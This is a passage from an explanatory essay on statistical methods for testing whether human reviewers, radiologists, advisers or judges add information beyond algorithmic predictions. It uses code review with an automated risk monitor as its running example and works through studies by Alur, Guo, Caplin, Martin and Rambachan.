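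Useful actions may also be associated with bad outcomes. An adviser who notices that a student is in trouble may help, but the student may still do worse than average. Schechtman and colleagues therefore tested for both positive and negative associations, whereas the original test detects only decisions that match the outcomes better than chance. Of 20 kinds of action, five were significantly associated with either grades or staying enrolled. Helping with a degree plan was associated with high grades, while discussing problems with progress towards a degree was associated with low grades, most likely because advisers had this conversation with students who were already struggling.

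Students whose advisers recommended a schedule were more likely to stay enrolled, but this may have nothing to do with the advisers' judgment. Students who intend to come back next term are more likely to ask for a schedule. For better evidence, Schechtman and colleagues read the advisers' written comments and found that advisers often considered factors such as money troubles and family circumstances. Unlike the test, such comments can show where a decision came from.

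The researchers estimate that two thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly based on such knowledge. This figure greatly overstates the advisers' expertise because it counts every instance of the five kinds of action. The researchers also matched students only on the current semester and what the university knew at enrolment, so an adviser who reacted to last term's grades would appear to have private information, even though an algorithm could easily use those grades.

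A code reviewer who asks for fixes is in much the same position as an adviser, which is another reason to test the version she first read.

### Cases that no model can tell apart

ExpertTest needs matching cases, which quickly become scarce. In the bleeding data, 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups whose members had identical inputs, and most groups contained only a handful of people. This is enough to test whether the doctors had extra information overall, but not to find out which patients they knew more about.

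In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues relax the requirement. Instead of looking for cases with the same features, they look for groups of cases that no model in some chosen class can tell apart. They call such a group *algorithmically indistinguishable*. The class might be a few existing models, or every decision tree up to a certain size. A group S is indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class:

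| Cov( f(X), ω | X in S ) | ≤ α

Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is now a small tolerance rather than a significance level. The group a change belongs to may strongly predict its risk, but within the group, no model in the class can do much to separate the faulty changes from the sound ones. If the reviewer's decisions still predict faults there, she is contributing something that those models can't.

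When the class contains only a few models, the auditor can easily form the groups without retraining anything. Within a group, each model gives about the same output for every case. For a very large class, Alur and colleagues use an algorithm that keeps improving a prediction until no model in the class can improve it much further, then group cases with similar final predictions.

They also prove that using the human's judgment within these groups improves predictions by a guaranteed amount. Let p(d) be the best straight-line prediction of the state from the human's judgment. For an accept or reject, this is just the fault rate among the changes in the group that received that decision. Then for every model f in the class:

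E[ (ω − p(d))² | S ] + 4·Cov(ω, d | S)² ≤ E[ (ω − f(X))² | S ] + 2α

Suppose half the changes in a group are faulty, and the reviewer rejects 60% of the faulty ones and 40% of the sound ones. The covariance between rejection and faultiness is 0.05, so predictions that use her decisions will have a squared error at least 4 × 0.05² − 2α = 0.01 − 2α lower than that of any model in the class. If α is zero, the best model's squared error is 0.25, and using her decisions lowers it to 0.24. If α is 0.005, the guarantee is only that using her decisions is no worse than using the best model.

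A related result provides a test for models that give yes-or-no answers. If the covariance between the reviewer's decisions and the faults in a group exceeds √(α/2), no model in the class can account for everything her decisions reveal about those faults. With α at 0.005 the limit is 0.05, which the reviewer's covariance in this example does not exceed. Both results assume that the auditor knows the groups and covariances exactly. With real data the groups are approximate, and the auditor should check the reviewer's decisions on cases that were not used to form the groups.

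A positive result could mean that the reviewer knows something that isn't in the features, or that she combines the features in a way that no model in the class can. The lens model's C has the same ambiguity.

### X-rays and escape rooms

Alur and colleagues tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms that had done well in a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. Three radiologists read the same images and did about as well overall as the algorithms. All eight algorithms classified 148 of the images as positive, so none of them could separate true cases from false alarms within that group, but the radiologists could to some extent. The published rates imply that 106 of these images were truly positive and 42 were negative, which gives the following counts.

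| | Positives recognised (of 106) | Negatives recognised (of 42) | Correct (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The radiologists' readings clearly carried information, since each radiologist was more likely to call an image negative when it was truly negative. But replacing the algorithms' answers with theirs would hardly have improved accuracy. Using Radiologist 1's answers would have removed 18 false alarms but missed 17 real cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to raise a false alarm. Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these images, but their correlation measure gives zero to any algorithm that returns the same answer for every image.

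The radiologists in this study saw only the images, so they had no private information. The result shows that the eight algorithms missed something visible in the X-rays, which a better algorithm might find. The eight were competition models from several years ago, so a better algorithm may well exist by now.

The truth label is also a problem, because it was the majority vote of five other radiologists looking at the same images. If most radiologists dismiss a certain kind of faint shadow, the three will tend to agree with the five whether or not the lung has collapsed. A label based on a later CT scan would avoid this.

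Another of their examples doesn't have this problem, because the true answer is a matter of fact. People looked at photos of groups who had just attempted an escape room, a game in which players solve puzzles to get out, and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The models used 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were smiling. Alur and colleagues considered every decision tree up to five levels deep and built a predictor that these trees could not substantially improve. It was right for 72.2% of photos. The people guessing were in four sets with different amounts of training, and the best set was right for 67.3%.

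Sorting the photos by the model's prediction produced three groups of roughly 260 to 310 photos each. In every group, the guesses of all four sets of people helped to predict who had escaped. These people probably noticed something that the 33 features left out, such as posture or the mood of the people pictured. A model given the photos themselves might detect it too. This is better evidence of human information than the X-ray result because the label is objective, but the models lacked this information only because of how researchers had converted the photos into features.

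### Choosing a test

The choice depends on how many cases match and how broad a claim the auditor wants to make. If the features are few and coarse, as in the bleeding study, matching on all of them supports the broadest claim, a claim about every algorithm that uses those features. In code review, a monitor reads the whole change and no two changes are the same, so the auditor has to settle for a narrower claim about one monitor or a class of models.

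Matching on the monitor's score is probably the best first test for a team that wants to know whether reviewers add anything to its current monitor, because close matches are plentiful and the result applies directly to that monitor. Alur and colleagues also ran this version on the bleeding data, pairing patients by their overall score instead of its nine inputs. At 1,000 pairs, the split was 36 to 3, much the same as before.

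A team considering replacing its monitor could run several candidates on the same changes and group the changes by the candidates' outputs, as in the X-ray study. If the reviewers' decisions still predict faults where all the candidates agree, none of the candidates captures everything the reviewers know. The groups also show where the reviewers' judgment helps, which a single p-value can't. This takes more data, because each group needs enough decisions and outcomes. Testing many groups also increases the chance that the decisions look informative in one of them by luck.

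### When the test finds nothing

If the auditor can't reject the null hypothesis, the reviewer may have nothing to add, but there are several other possible explanations. In code review, the most likely is often that there are too few informative pairs.

Suppose 2% of changes are faulty, and a reviewer rejects 40% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. She is clearly useful, but in 200 pairs of changes with the same score, only about eight pairs will contain exactly one faulty change. She will reject only the faulty change in about three of those, and only the sound one in fewer than one. Even if she rejected only the faulty change in three pairs and only the sound one in none, coin tosses would do the same one time in eight. With 2,000 pairs the split would be about 28 to 5, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Schechtman and colleagues had the same problem with actions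 that advisers rarely took, and with outcomes that nearly all students shared.

Simulations by Alur and colleagues give a rough idea of how many pairs the test needs. Every simulated pair was informative. To detect an expert 80% of the time, the test needed about 150 pairs if the expert got 60% of them right, but only about 25 if the expert got 75% right. In the bleeding study, fewer than one pair in twenty was informative. At that rate, 150 informative pairs would require nearly 7,000 cases.

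More data won't help if the reviewer's decisions don't reflect what she knows. This can happen when her doubts are too small to justify a rejection, or when she follows the monitor's flag. Her knowledge may also help her judge some changes and mislead her about others, so that her good and bad decisions cancel out when the auditor adds up all the pairs.

A team should therefore not remove a human check just because ExpertTest found nothing. The auditor should report how many informative pairs there were and how good a reviewer would have to be for the test to detect her expertise. The auditor learns almost nothing about a reviewer from three such pairs, but if there were hundreds, evenly split, her recorded decisions probably add little on average to the features the auditor matched on.

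## Putting a value on the information in decisions

ExpertTest can show that a reviewer's decisions contain information the monitor lacks, but not how much better a team could decide by using it. Guo and colleagues measure this with the benchmark R. They define the *agent-complementary information value* of a signal V as the most it could add for someone who already has an agent's decisions:

Value of V beyond the decisions = R(decisions and V) − R(decisions)

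The agent can be a person, an AI, or a person with AI help. If the agent is the reviewer and V is the monitor's flag, the formula gives the value the flag adds to her decisions. Swapping the flag and her decisions gives R(flag and decisions) − R(flag), the value her decisions add to the flag. Both values contain errors because they use her coarse accept or reject decisions in place of what she knows.

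### How the payoff changes the answer

Suppose 500 of 10,000 changes are faulty. The reviewer rejects 200 changes, 100 of them faulty. The team tests every change she rejects, so it knows which of those 200 are faulty.

If the payoff is accuracy, her decisions have no value. Following them gets 9,500 changes right (9,400 correctly accepted and 100 correctly rejected), the same number as approving everything.

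Now suppose a missed fault counts as a loss of 10 and a wrong rejection as a loss of 1. Approving everything gives a total loss of 5,000. Following her decisions gives a loss of 4,000 from the 400 faults she misses and 100 from the sound changes she rejects, or 4,100 in total, so the same decisions now reduce the loss by 900.

| Cost of a missed fault | Lowest cost without her decisions | Lowest cost with them | Saving |
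|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 400 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 4,100 | 900 |
| 19 | 9,500 | 7,700 | 1,800 |
| 22 | 9,500 | 8,900 | 600 |
| 25 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 0 |

Her decisions are worth most when a missed fault costs 19, because without them the team would do equally well by approving everything or rejecting everything. They are worth nothing again when that cost exceeds 23.5. About 4% of the changes she accepts are faulty, which is then too high a risk, so the team should reject everything whatever she decides.

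### What the reviewer adds to the monitor

Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 of the same changes, and 300 of those are faulty. If missing a fault counts as a loss of 10 and rejecting a sound change as a loss of 1, the team should reject any group in which more than 1 change in 11 is faulty.

| Reviewer | Monitor | Changes | Faulty | Best decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Flag | 150 | 80 | Reject | 70 |
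| Rejects | No flag | 50 | 20 | Reject | 30 |
| Accepts | Flag | 850 | 220 | Reject | 630 |
| Accepts | No flag | 8,950 | 180 | Accept | 1,800 |

With the flag alone, the best policy is to reject the flagged changes, which costs 2,700. Adding her decisions lowers the cost to 2,530, so they are worth 170 beyond the monitor. They are worth 900 on their own, but add less here because the monitor had already flagged 80 of the 100 faulty changes she rejected. Adding the monitor to her decisions lowers the cost from 4,100 to 2,530, so the monitor is worth 1,570 beyond her decisions.

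A team choosing between two monitors should compare them in the same way. Amin and colleagues point out that a better score on a standard test shows that an AI's output is worth more by itself, but how much the output helps a human depends on its value when combined with the human's own information.

Evaluating signals one at a time can also miss the value they have together. When decisions are scored by accuracy, neither her decisions nor the monitor's flag has any value alone. But 80 of the 150 changes that she rejects and the monitor flags are faulty, so rejecting only those 150 gets 10 more changes right than approving everything.

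When there are several signals, Guo and colleagues divide the credit among them using the *Shapley value*, a signal's average contribution across every possible order of adding the signals. In the example with costs of 10 and 1, the reviewer's decisions contribute 900 if they are added first and 170 if they are added second, for an average of 535. The monitor's average is 1,935, and the two averages add up to the full saving of 2,470. But a team that already has the monitor and is deciding whether to keep the reviewer needs the 170, because it will keep the monitor either way.

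Guo and colleagues also define an *instance-level* value, the gain from one reading of a signal. When the team already knows the reviewer's decisions, a flag saves an average of 1.57 per flagged change, because the team would reject the 850 flagged changes that she accepts. The absence of a flag saves nothing, because the team would follow her decision anyway. In this example, the team could therefore show her the monitor's result only when the monitor flags a change.

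### Estimating the value from data

In real data the auditor has to estimate the fault rates. The method has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the cases for testing.
2. On the remaining cases, fit one model that predicts the chance of a fault from the decision and V, and another that predicts it from the decision alone.
3. For each test case, choose the action with the best expected payoff according to each model.
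4. Score both choices against the actual outcome, and average the difference.

With only a few possible decisions and signals, the "model" can be the fault rate in each group, as in the table above. The true value can't be negative, since anyone can ignore V, but the estimate can be negative if the model that uses V has learned patterns that don't hold in the test cases. Small groups also make the estimate imprecise. The figure of 170 depends on just 50 changes, so sampling error could easily move it by about 90 in either direction.

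The auditor has to group similar images or texts to avoid overfitting. The procedure in *Explanations are a Means to an End* tries different numbers of groups, such as 10, 20, and up to 100. It keeps the grouping with the highest payoff among those whose payoff is at most 0.01 higher on the training cases than on the test cases. Because the test cases help to choose the grouping, its estimated payoff is probably slightly too high. An auditor with enough data could check the estimate on a third set of cases.

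Grouping also means that someone who sees the original case can beat the benchmark, because she may use details that the groups leave out. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend showing participants the grouped version in any experiment that compares them with the benchmark. That would be hard in code review, since nobody can review a blend of 40 similar changes. An auditor of code review should therefore expect that good reviewers may beat the estimated benchmark.

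**Calibration** matters because the method turns predicted probabilities into decisions. If a model is calibrated, about 5% of the changes it rates as 5% likely to be faulty are faulty, and the same holds for other probabilities. If 15% of those changes were faulty, a team with a threshold of 1 in 11 would wrongly accept them all. Guo and colleagues prove that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, correcting such mistakes could raise the estimated value by at most twice the average calibration error.

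This doesn't guarantee that the estimate is close to the truth. A model that predicted the overall fault rate for every change would be perfectly calibrated, but the estimated value of every signal would be zero. In one chest X-ray analysis, the estimated value of the same image data was 0.076, 0.086 or 0.108, depending on the type of model used. The neural network had the best prediction score of the three but gave the lowest value. This is odd because the payoff function was the same kind of prediction score, so the best predictor should have given the highest value if all three models shared a baseline. Auditors should try more than one type of model and report how much the estimate changes.

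### When the payoff function is uncertain

A team may not know how much worse a missed fault is than a wrong rejection, so Guo and colleagues repeat the valuation over all *proper scoring rules*, the payoff functions that reward people for reporting their probabilities honestly. Any payoff function for accepting and rejecting has an equivalent rule of this kind, in which the person reports a probability and the rule scores the decision that would be best for someone who holds that belief.

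There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, but when the state has two values, the auditor only has to check a family called V-shaped rules. Each has a threshold μ and treats a reported fault probability above μ as a rejection and any other as an acceptance. It penalizes a missed fault (1 − μ)/μ times as heavily as a wrong rejection, so a threshold of 1/11 makes the penalty for a missed fault 10 times as large. Every other proper scoring rule is equivalent to a weighted mixture of V-shaped rules. Therefore, if one signal has at least as high a benchmark as another at every threshold, the first signal is worth at least as much under every payoff function, which is Blackwell's ordering again.

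Which of two signals is more informative often depends on how much loss each kind of error causes. Suppose a stricter reviewer rejects 1,000 of the 10,000 changes, and 200 of those she rejects are faulty. If a missed fault causes a loss of 5, her decisions reduce the total loss by 200, compared with 400 for the original reviewer's. If it causes a loss of 10, her decisions reduce the total by 1,200, compared with 900.

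*Explanations are a Means to an End* also suggests reporting a signal's value under the least favourable payoff function. This value is zero for nearly any imperfect signal, because some payoff functions penalise one kind of error so heavily that the signal never changes the decision. The worst-case value is more useful for ranking signals, or when the range of costs is limited. If the team agrees that a missed fault costs between 5 and 20 times as much as a wrong rejection, the original reviewer's decisions save at least 400.

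### Chest X-rays and deepfakes

Guo and colleagues' chest X-ray demonstration used blood test results as the state and tested the five AI models on 12,229 images. Each model added information value beyond the radiologists' reports equal to at least 20% of the value of the reports and all five models together. VisionTransformer added the most at every threshold, but its lead was small.

The 20% may overstate what the AI could add to a radiologist's knowledge. Before the calculation, a program reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so any further detail the radiologist had written down counted as missing. The radiologists also wrote the reports for ordinary medical purposes rather than to predict the blood tests.

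In the deepfake experiment, viewers could revise their answers after seeing the AI's prediction. Doing so raised the share of the total information value captured by their answers from about 15% to about 30%, compared with 65% for the AI's predictions. The revised answers therefore lacked more than half of the value in the AI's predictions.

I think the figures fit better with viewers who followed the AI in some cases and ignored it in others, without being good at judging when to follow it. Guo and colleagues conclude instead that viewers were "simply relying on AI predictions", but if every viewer had copied the AI, their answers would have contained the same 65% as its predictions.

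The original study, *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), gives a more favourable picture. It reports that people and the model were about equally accurate, and that people who saw the model's predictions were more accurate than either alone. Part of the difference may be that accuracy measures how good the answers are as given, while information value measures how well someone could do by making the best use of them. Suppose half of all videos are fake, and an AI gives a 99% chance of being fake to a group of videos of which 60% are fake, and a 1% chance to a group of which 40% are. Its quadratic score is 0.61, below the 0.75 for always saying 50%. Someone who knew how overconfident the AI was could convert its reports to 60% and 40% and score 0.76. An AI can therefore have more useful information than people do without scoring better.

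The information values show that assisted viewers failed to use much of the information the AI gave them, but not that they performed worse than the AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) offers one reason for the unused information. The benchmark assumes a user who knows exactly how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, while real users are unsure how good the AI is. In the paper's model, uncertain users have much more room to benefit reliably if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with their own.

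### Does a higher value mean more help?

If complementary value is a good guide for choosing an AI, people should improve more with an AI that has more of it. Guo and colleagues tested this in the house-price experiment, which they designed so that one AI would have more complementary value than the other. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales. One AI used all six features, with noise added to reduce its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could interpret.

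The two AIs had almost the same average error, 14.3% for the six-feature AI and 14.5% for the four-feature one. The six-feature AI had a higher complementary value, because ideal use of it could reduce the error by 4.61 percentage points, compared with 2.00 for the four-feature AI. Participants' errors fell by 6.24 points with the six-feature AI and 5.96 with the four-feature AI. This matched the predicted order, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.555).

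Both improvements were larger than the complementary values. This is possible because the complementary values are measured against the best use anyone could make of people's guesses, while the improvements are measured against the guesses themselves. If most people guess too low, an AI can help a lot by getting them to guess higher, even if it has no information that their guesses lack. Either AI could do that, which may be why they helped about equally.

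The experiment also varied the explanation. Some participants saw none. Others saw a table made with SHAP, a standard method that divides an AI's prediction into contributions from each feature. A third group saw the same table with highlights on the features that gave the AI the most information beyond people's own guesses. Guo and colleagues identified these features using the instance-level value and a separate set of guesses that they had collected beforehand.

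| Fall in error (percentage points) | No explanation | SHAP table | SHAP table with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-feature AI | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four-feature AI | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

The six-feature AI's overall lead comes entirely from the participants who saw highlights. In the other two groups, the four-feature AI helped slightly more. With the six-feature AI, highlights improved results by about one point over either alternative, and both differences were statistically significant. Participants who saw them also gave final answers that were further from the AI's on average, so they don't seem to have gained by copying it more closely. With the four-feature AI, highlights were associated with a smaller improvement, possibly because they drew attention to features that people already understood.

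The experiment is therefore decent evidence that pointing out complementary information can help people when there is plenty of it, but weak evidence that a team can choose the more helpful AI by comparing complementary values. Guo and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and call for tests in real use, where people or AIs may have private information that nobody planned.

They also compared four tasks from an existing dataset, in which 1,088 people gave answers before and after seeing an AI's advice. The AI's complementary value was highest for a task about art, followed by sarcasm, census data and cities. The reductions in people's squared error followed the same order, except that cities ranked above census data, but four tasks are too few to establish a pattern. The reductions were only 12% to 37% as large as the complementary values.

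### Valuing explanations

An explanation computed from the code and the monitor's score can't add anything for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. *Explanations are a Means to an End* therefore asks how much an explanation might help people use information they would otherwise miss.

Its starting point is the *theoretic value*, R(case features) − R(∅), which is what ideal use of the case would gain over knowing nothing about it, and is the same for every explanation. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that researchers shouldn't use the task to test explanations if this value is small, because even perfect use of the case would make little difference.

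The *human-complementary value*, R(case features) − R(decisions), is the part of the available payoff that people's decisions leave unused when they have no explanation. Guo and colleagues divide it into two parts. The first, R(decisions and explanation) − R(decisions), is the value of the information that someone could get directly from the explanation. To gain the rest, people would have to get more information from the case itself, perhaps with the explanation's help. The *behavioural value* is how much people's average payoff changes when an experimenter gives them the explanation.

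In a medical example, the payoff was 1 for a biopsy that found disease, 0 for one that didn't and 0.5 for no biopsy. The theoretic and human-complementary values were both about 0.12, so the yes-or-no decisions the researchers derived from radiologists' reports had almost no value on their own. This payoff function favours a biopsy only when disease is more likely than not, so it may hide useful doubts, as accuracy does in code review.

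Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two earlier experiments. One came from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), which asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Unaided participants were right 51.1% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. Accuracy was 61.9% among participants who saw the AI's answer, 72.5% among those who also saw a heatmap highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's answer, and 69.7% among those who saw the answer along with similar reviews as examples.

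The baseline in the reanalysis was people who saw only the AI's answer. Their decisions contained about a fifth of the theoretic value. The heatmaps and examples directly provided between 26% and 39% of the human-complementary value. Guo and colleagues say this fits the behavioural results, in which heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and examples by 8.

The tasks in the other experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), included judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. The researchers chose cases on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations produced no significant further gain. In the reanalysis, almost none of the explanations provided information beyond people's decisions, and their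 behavioural values ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the lack of further gain before anyone ran the experiment.

Both results may have a simpler cause. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. In the hotel task, the AI was far more accurate than people, so accepting more of its answers would raise their accuracy even if they learned nothing from the explanations. In the beer and book tasks, people and the AI were similarly accurate, so the gains and losses would roughly cancel.

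Lai and Tan's experiment supports this account. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points in the reanalysis, so much of the real heatmaps' 10-point effect may have come from extra trust. Telling people that the AI was 87% accurate, with no explanation, led to 74.6% accuracy, slightly higher than with the real heatmaps. But people agreed with the AI 78.7% of the time with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones, so the heatmaps' content probably had some effect.

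A team testing explanations for its code monitor could also test random highlights. It should separately check the code changes that the monitor got wrong. Reviewers should overrule more of those errors if an explanation helps them use what they know, and fewer if it only makes them trust the monitor more.

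## Separating knowledge from preferences and mistakes

Suppose the reviewer rejects a change that the monitor gave a low risk score. She may know something the monitor doesn't. She may agree that the risk is low but care more about missed faults than the auditor assumes. Or she may be wrong about the risk. The methods described so far can't reliably tell these explanations apart. Valuing her decisions requires a payoff function that she may not share, and ExpertTest doesn't show whether she uses her information well.

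Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called *revealed preference*. This is harder when people choose under uncertainty and know things the analyst doesn't. The analyst can still look for a combination of preferences and private information under which the decisions would make sense. If no combination works, the person is making mistakes.

### Switching every decision at once

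Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, give the basic condition. Take all the cases in which someone chose action a, and imagine that they had chosen action b in every one of them. If they use their information well, this wholesale switch can't raise their expected payoff. With P(a, ω) for how often they choose a in state ω, and S for their own payoff function, every pair of actions must satisfy:

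Σ_ω P(a, ω) · S(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω P(a, ω) · S(b, ω)

The condition is necessary because someone who picks the best action in each case can't gain by switching in all of them. It is also sufficient. If it holds and the person's only information was a signal with one value for each action, following that signal would be optimal, so at least one kind of private information explains the decisions.

The reviewer rejected 200 of 10,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, and accepted 9,800, 400 of them faulty. Suppose a wrong rejection counts as a loss of 1 and a missed fault as a loss of m. Her acceptances led to a loss of 400m, and rejecting those changes would have led to a loss of 9,400, so accepting them makes sense only if m is at most 23.5. Her rejections led to a loss of 100, and accepting those changes would have led to a loss of 100m, so rejecting them makes sense only if m is at least 1. Her decisions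 therefore make sense if she considers a missed fault between 1 and 23.5 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If she considers it 50 times as bad, she accepts too many changes.

This is a wide range, and the condition is easy to pass. Even a reviewer who tossed a coin would pass, because 5% of the changes she accepted and 5% of those she rejected would be faulty. Her decisions would fit someone who knows nothing and considers a missed fault exactly 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection, which makes accepting and rejecting equally good to her. A reviewer fails for every value of m only if her accepted changes are faulty more often than her rejected ones.

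Giving people more options narrows the range. *Revealed Bayesian Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) gives an example with a safe third option, such as handing a change to a colleague. Half of all changes are faulty. The reviewer accepts a quarter of the changes, all of them sound. She rejects another quarter, of which 80% are faulty, and hands over the rest, of which 60% are faulty. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. Rejecting the changes she handed over would have been worth an average of 0.6 each, so handing over must be worth at least 0.6. Rejecting the changes she did reject was worth an average of 0.8 each, so handing over can be worth at most 0.8.

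A reviewer who satisfies the condition may still have looked too briefly. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls on a screen were red. The reward for a correct answer ranged from a 5% to a 95% chance of a cash prize. At every reward level, their answers as a group satisfied the condition, so they made good use of what they had noticed. But they were right 67% of the time at the lowest reward and 75% at the highest, so they could have noticed more when the reward was low. Higher rewards also improved performance when people counted balls or compared shapes, but the evidence was much weaker when they judged angles. A reviewer's apparent lack of knowledge may therefore partly reflect how little reason the team gives her to care.

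The condition also assumes that people know how their impressions relate to outcomes. In a 2011 draft of the paper, Caplin and Martin justify this by supposing that people have learned from trial and error in a familiar setting. Code reviewers may not have had the chance to learn this way. A reviewer can keep the same wrong belief for years if nobody tells her which changes she accepted later failed, or tests the ones she rejected.

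### Comparing groups that share the same costs

Rambachan makes the test more demanding by comparing groups of cases. In his model, a reviewer sees the recorded features of a change and some private information, which can take any form. She estimates the chance of a fault and chooses the decision with the best expected payoff. Among changes with the same recorded features, her estimates must average out to the true fault rate.

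The auditor divides the recorded features into two sets. Features in the first set may affect both the overseer's preferences and her beliefs. One example is which system a change touches, because she may be stricter with payments code, where faults do more damage. The auditor assumes that features in the second set, such as how often the file has broken before, can affect only her beliefs about how likely a fault is. This assumption is called an *exclusion restriction*, because it excludes those features from her preferences.

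Among changes that share every feature in the first set, she should use one threshold. If a missed fault is m times as bad as a wrong rejection, she should reject a change when she thinks its chance of being faulty is above 1/(1 + m), and accept it when the chance is below that. Rambachan proves that her decisions fit the model if and only if, among such changes:

highest fault rate in any group she accepted ≤ lowest possible ceiling on the fault rate in any group she rejected

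The groups here differ only in features that can't affect the reviewer's preferences. The auditor may not know the outcomes of all the rejected changes, so the ceiling for a group is the highest fault rate among its rejected changes that is consistent with the evidence. Using the ceiling gives the reviewer the benefit of the doubt.

Suppose her threshold is 25%. She then accepts a change only if she thinks it has at most a 25% chance of being faulty. If her beliefs are accurate, then in any group, at most 25% of the changes she accepts will be faulty, and at least 25% of those she rejects will be. Some threshold must therefore lie between the two sides of the inequality. If none does, she has made what Rambachan calls a *systematic prediction mistake*.

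The following case breaks the rule. Type A changes edit old files with no automated tests, and type B changes edit well-tested files. All the changes concern the payments system and are equally urgent, and the auditor assumes that the type doesn't affect the reviewer's preferences. Of the type A changes the reviewer approved, 30% turned out to be faulty. The team followed up on the type B changes she rejected and found that at most 20% were faulty.

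No single threshold can explain both decisions, because approving the type A changes makes sense only if her threshold is at least 30%, and rejecting the type B changes makes sense only if it is at most 20%. Equivalently, a missed fault would have to be at most 2.3 times as bad as a wrong rejection to justify the approvals, but at least 4 times as bad to justify the rejections.

She could have done better however she weighed the two kinds of error. If she had rejected 100 of those type A changes and accepted 100 of those type B changes, she would have let through at most 20 faulty changes instead of 30, and wrongly rejected 70 sound changes instead of at least 80.

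Private information can't explain this either. The 30% is the fault rate among the type A changes she approved, so it already reflects anything reassuring she may have seen in them. If what she saw had been stronger evidence that the changes were sound, fewer of them would have been faulty.

Suppose that type A changes are mostly urgent repairs, and that wrongly rejecting one leaves customers unable to pay. For these she might consider a missed fault only twice as bad as a wrong rejection, which gives a threshold of 33%. For type B changes, which can wait, she might consider it five times as bad, which gives a threshold of 17%. With these thresholds, it is consistent to approve type A changes at 30% and reject type B changes at 20%.

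The two versions have the same decisions and outcomes and differ only in the assumption about her preferences, so the auditor has to defend that assumption. Rambachan suggests relying on the field's usual assumptions or on legal or social rules about what ought to matter, or repeating the test under several assumptions. In code review, a written policy would help most. If the policy says that strictness should depend only on which system a change touches, a contradiction shows that the reviewer has either misjudged the risks or departed from the policy, and the team would want to know about either.

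Unrecorded preferences are harder to deal with. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give the example of a defendant's family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court. If these make the defendant more likely to miss a court date but also make detention seem more harmful, a sensible judge could appear to be making mistakes. The same could happen to a reviewer who knows that a customer urgently needs a change. She may knowingly accept more risk because of the urgency, which may also make a fault more likely by hurrying the programmer. In the model, private information can affect her beliefs but not her costs, so the auditor would call her decision a mistake.

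### When any decisions can be explained

Rambachan also proves that the test can't find mistakes under two common conditions.

The first is that every recorded feature may affect preferences. The auditor must then allow a separate threshold for every combination of features, and can no longer compare type A with type B. Within each combination, a suitable threshold exists as long as the rejected changes could be at least as risky as the accepted ones. A reviewer who accepted very risky changes to one file and rejected very safe changes to another would pass, because she might care about the two files differently. The auditor could still catch her if follow-up showed that, among changes with identical features, the rejected ones were safer than the accepted ones.

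The second is that the outcomes of rejected changes could be anything. Suppose a reviewer rejects every change submitted on a Tuesday, and nobody tests them. All of them could have been faulty, and she could somehow have known. That would be a strange coincidence, but the log doesn't rule it out. An exclusion restriction doesn't help, because the fault rate in every rejected group could be as high as 100%.

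An ordinary code review log often meets the second condition and may meet both. Neither adding more code changes to the log nor better modeling which changes are risky will help. The auditor has to limit the missing outcomes by following up on rejections or comparing randomly assigned reviewers. The auditor usually also has to argue that some features don't affect preferences.

The ceiling also has to be low enough to reveal a mistake. If the type A changes are at 30%, a ceiling of 20% for the rejected type B changes is low enough, but 50% isn't. Comparing a strict reviewer with a lenient one can easily leave a ceiling as high as 50%, and the team would then need to follow up directly.

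### Bail judges in New York

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 busiest bail judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013, each of whom had decided at least 5,000 cases. He used the random assignment of cases to put bounds on how often detained defendants would have missed court dates if released.

Even with this much data, exact comparisons were impossible because reducing the defendants' records to yes-or-no features produced 134,062 combinations, with about four cases in each. Rambachan instead trained a model on defendants released by other judges and sorted cases into ten levels of predicted risk. He then checked whether the riskier defendants a judge released missed court at a higher rate than the maximum possible rate for the safer defendants the judge detained. If the model predicts poorly, this grouping can hide mistakes, but it can't make mistakes appear where there are none,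 except through sampling error.

| What may affect the judge's preferences | Judges who fail the test |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded features | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

These figures include a correction for testing 25 judges at once. Without it, about half the judges fail. The corrected figures are lower bounds, because a judge can make mistakes that the test misses. In the published version (2024), Rambachan again reports that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes.

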